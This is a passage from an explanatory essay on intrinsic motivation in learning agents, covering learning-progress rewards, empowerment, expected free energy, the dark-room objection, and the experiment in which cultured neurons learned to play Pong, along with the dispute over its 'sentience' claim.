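A common remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in error over time. At the screen, the error stays at 0.25, so the reward is zero. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which applies these ideas to language-model agents, describes the change as a move from rewarding what surprises an agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand. Empowerment doesn't reward watching the screen either, because the robot can't control what the screen shows. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) compares this with Martin Seligman's idea of learned helplessness,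 in which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or no effect.

Learning progress is hard to measure, because an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation before and after it learns. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is

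reward = estimated earlier error − present error,

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. In one test, an image of a handwritten 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A competing method took about 400 steps, and another kept rewarding the random digits. By this measure, it makes no difference whether a covered camera delivers blackness or static, since the agent can't learn anything more from either.

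Hou and colleagues also tested how widely a simulated car explored under different motives. In the noisy version, the car had an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible combinations of position and speed that the car visited, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent gets a reward for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
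| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance in time from earlier states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Prediction error, counting only features it can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced the performance of learning progress the least, but three competing methods did better here when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is uncertain, because its results varied a lot between runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, it visited the most in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340, and did about as well as the best competitor in the version without noise. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most such methods never score, it scored within 20 million steps, while an earlier method needed about 50 million.

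### Being curious offline

All these agents received new observations throughout. A robot with capped sensors can still run its prediction loop, but it can't compare its predictions with the world, so it never detects an error or any progress. Disagreement among models, however, doesn't require a new observation. If the robot had trained several models before the caps went on, it could imagine each route and find where their predictions differ. It would then know what to investigate once the caps came off, although going there with the caps on would teach it nothing.

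An agent can also set itself problems. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* describes PowerPlay, a design in which the agent generates its own questions and looks for those that help it compress what it knows. A sealed machine that could check its own proofs might prefer theorems that improved its methods. This would give Chalmers's pure thinker a possible reason to prove one theorem rather than another. The random network could not use this approach because it has no way of checking anything.

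### Expected free energy

Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It combines getting what the agent prefers with finding things out. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) gives the expected free energy of a plan π as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(q(x|o) ‖ q(x|π))].

In the first term, p̃ is a probability distribution that is high for the observations o the agent prefers. The second term is the expected information gain, which measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state x, such as the agent's location. The agent favours plans with a low G.

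Suppose the robot's preferences give the charger reading a probability of 0.7 and the other three readings 0.1 each. It knows that A leads to the charger and B to the window. It thinks one of C and D leads to the desk and the other to the door, with either arrangement equally likely. For A, G is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. For B, it is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. C and D also lead to readings with a preference of 0.1, but trying either would show the robot where both lead. This information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 lowers G to about 1.61. The robot therefore ranks A first, C and D equal second, and B last.

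With poorer sensors, its preferences can only distinguish two readings. If the one for the charger and the window gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2, the robot will favour A and B over C and D, but it will have no reason to choose the charger over the window. With the caps on, every action brings the same reading, which tells it nothing, so G is the same for all four. Many versions of the theory also give an agent habits, a built-in probability h for each action, and make its choices proportional to

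h(a) × exp(−G(a)).

When G is the same for every action, it cancels out and only habits determine the choice, so a robot in the habit of turning left will keep turning left.

Information gain can fail to rank plans even when the sensors work. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) analyses a standard type of model in which the expected gain is the same for every plan. The gain can be used to rank plans again if sensor noise depends on the agent's state, as it would for a robot whose camera gave a clearer picture near the window.

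The information term can also lead to a version of the noise trap. The agent ignores static from a faulty sensor because it reveals nothing about the world, but it gains 0.69 from seeing how each coin toss lands, even after it has learned that the coin is fair. *Scaling active inference* (2019) adds a separate term for learning about the model itself. That term fades once there is nothing more to learn about the coin, but the original one remains.

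### How a ranking can return

An engineer can define the preferences over places instead of readings. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) allows either kind of preference. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) scores a plan by comparing the states it is likely to lead to with the preferred ones. If the engineer assigns the charger, as a place, a preference of 0.7, then A scores 0.36 again, even if the robot never gets a reading confirming its arrival.

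This works only if the robot can predict where A leads, which it learned to do while its sensors worked. An engineer could also make the sealed network rank its internal state 17 above its state 18. But nothing would make either state about a charger, so a system can rank its states without representing anything in the world.

Even a preference for certain readings can still rank the robot's actions if the robot learned its model before its sensors were capped. If the model still predicts that A will bring the charger reading, the robot will still rank A highest. It would also still calculate its empowerment as 2 bits. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's own estimate of its empowerment from the real value, which here is zero. The prediction is wrong but useful, because A does take the robot to the charger. But if the robot keeps learning under the caps, it will learn that every action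 leads to darkness and will no longer rank one above another. To avoid this, its model would need to be able to represent that its sensors are covered and that the office is still there.

### The dark room

Active inference starts from the claim that agents act to reduce surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, objects that a dark, silent room would then seem to suit them perfectly. He concludes that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise.

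The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The surprise of an observation o under the agent's model m is −ln p(o|m). If a person's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a long spell of darkness and 0.5 to an ordinary lit scene, the darkness has a surprise of about 4.6 and the scene about 0.7. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some expectations are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might well expect to spend a long time in the dark.

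Another reply is that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and rewards outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose nature was to sit in the dark would be just as "optimistic" when it entered the room.

The usual reply answers the objection, but the explanation then depends mostly on the model. Unless we can find out independently what an animal expects, we could explain almost any behaviour by saying that the animal expected to behave that way. People and bats can get their expectations from evolution and learning, but the sealed network has received none from either. If it learned its expectations from years of unchanging input, the dark room would be exactly what it expected, and reducing surprise would give it no reason to leave.

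### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested whether unpredictable input could drive learning in living cells that received very little input. They grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered in electrodes and connected each culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Each culture received information about the ball through eight electrodes. The ball's height determined which electrode was active, and its horizontal position determined the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second. Activity in other areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down, depending on the area.

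When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues predicted from active inference that the cells would change their activity to avoid the unpredictable input, and so play better.

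They analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes, including 101 with mouse cells and 138 with human cells. The controls were chips without cells, living cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information, and a simulation with a randomly moving paddle. Only the mouse and human cultures had significantly longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five, and by then they outperformed every control. The human cultures had started worse than the cell-free chips and the simulation, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. The sessions came from just nine mouse and eleven human cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent. The cultures did not reliably remember what they had learned from one day to the next.

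A further 486 sessions compared three kinds of feedback. Only cultures that received the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. A second group received silence after both hits and misses, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. Later in the session, this group still did better than a third, for which a missed ball bounced and play continued.

These results are the opposite of what prediction-error curiosity would produce, since an agent attracted to unpredictable input should miss on purpose. They fit a motive to avoid surprise better, but not perfectly. Silence is easy to predict, yet the cells' own activity became more disordered after silence than after the random pulses. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the random restart made even silent misses unpredictable, and they call their evidence supportive but not conclusive.

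The two kinds of pulses also differed in voltage, frequency and duration, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of predictability. Kagan and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that regular bursts may strengthen the connections that were just active while random ones disrupt them, which would require no preference for predictable input. The blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* compares the random pulses to a punishment. If that comparison is right, the motive was not wholly intrinsic, because the researchers decided to punish misses.

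### A dispute over "sentience"

The paper says the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior", and defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected to this claim in a letter to the same journal (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*). Tara Spires-Jones called the cells' behaviour "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses" in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022).

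Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" in a modest, technical sense, and they proposed that papers include glossaries. A definition prevents misreading only for people who read it, and most readers take "sentience" to mean feeling. A thermostat that learned from its mistakes might also meet the published definition. The experiment did not test whether it feels like anything to be one of the cultures.

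Whether the culture's activity has content is an easier question. During play, activity in the area that received the ball's position correlated more strongly with activity in the areas that moved the paddle. If a pattern of activity tracked the ball and helped the culture hit it, then under Shea's theory that pattern could represent the ball's position, or at least the position of the pulses. The culture would have to relearn the pattern in the next session.

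### Later work with cultured neurons

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm trained on 70. With so little practice, the cultures did better on various measures of play. This is evidence that they learn from few examples, but such algorithms normally train for far longer, and the result doesn't show which would play better after more practice. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, the company behind the original experiment.

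According to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, later work with a similar system found that during play the cultures' activity moved closer to criticality, a state on the border between order and disorder. Being near criticality wasn't enough for the cells to learn without feedback about the task. Another review, *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, reports that brain organoids have learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart, again with electrical feedback that depended on what they did.
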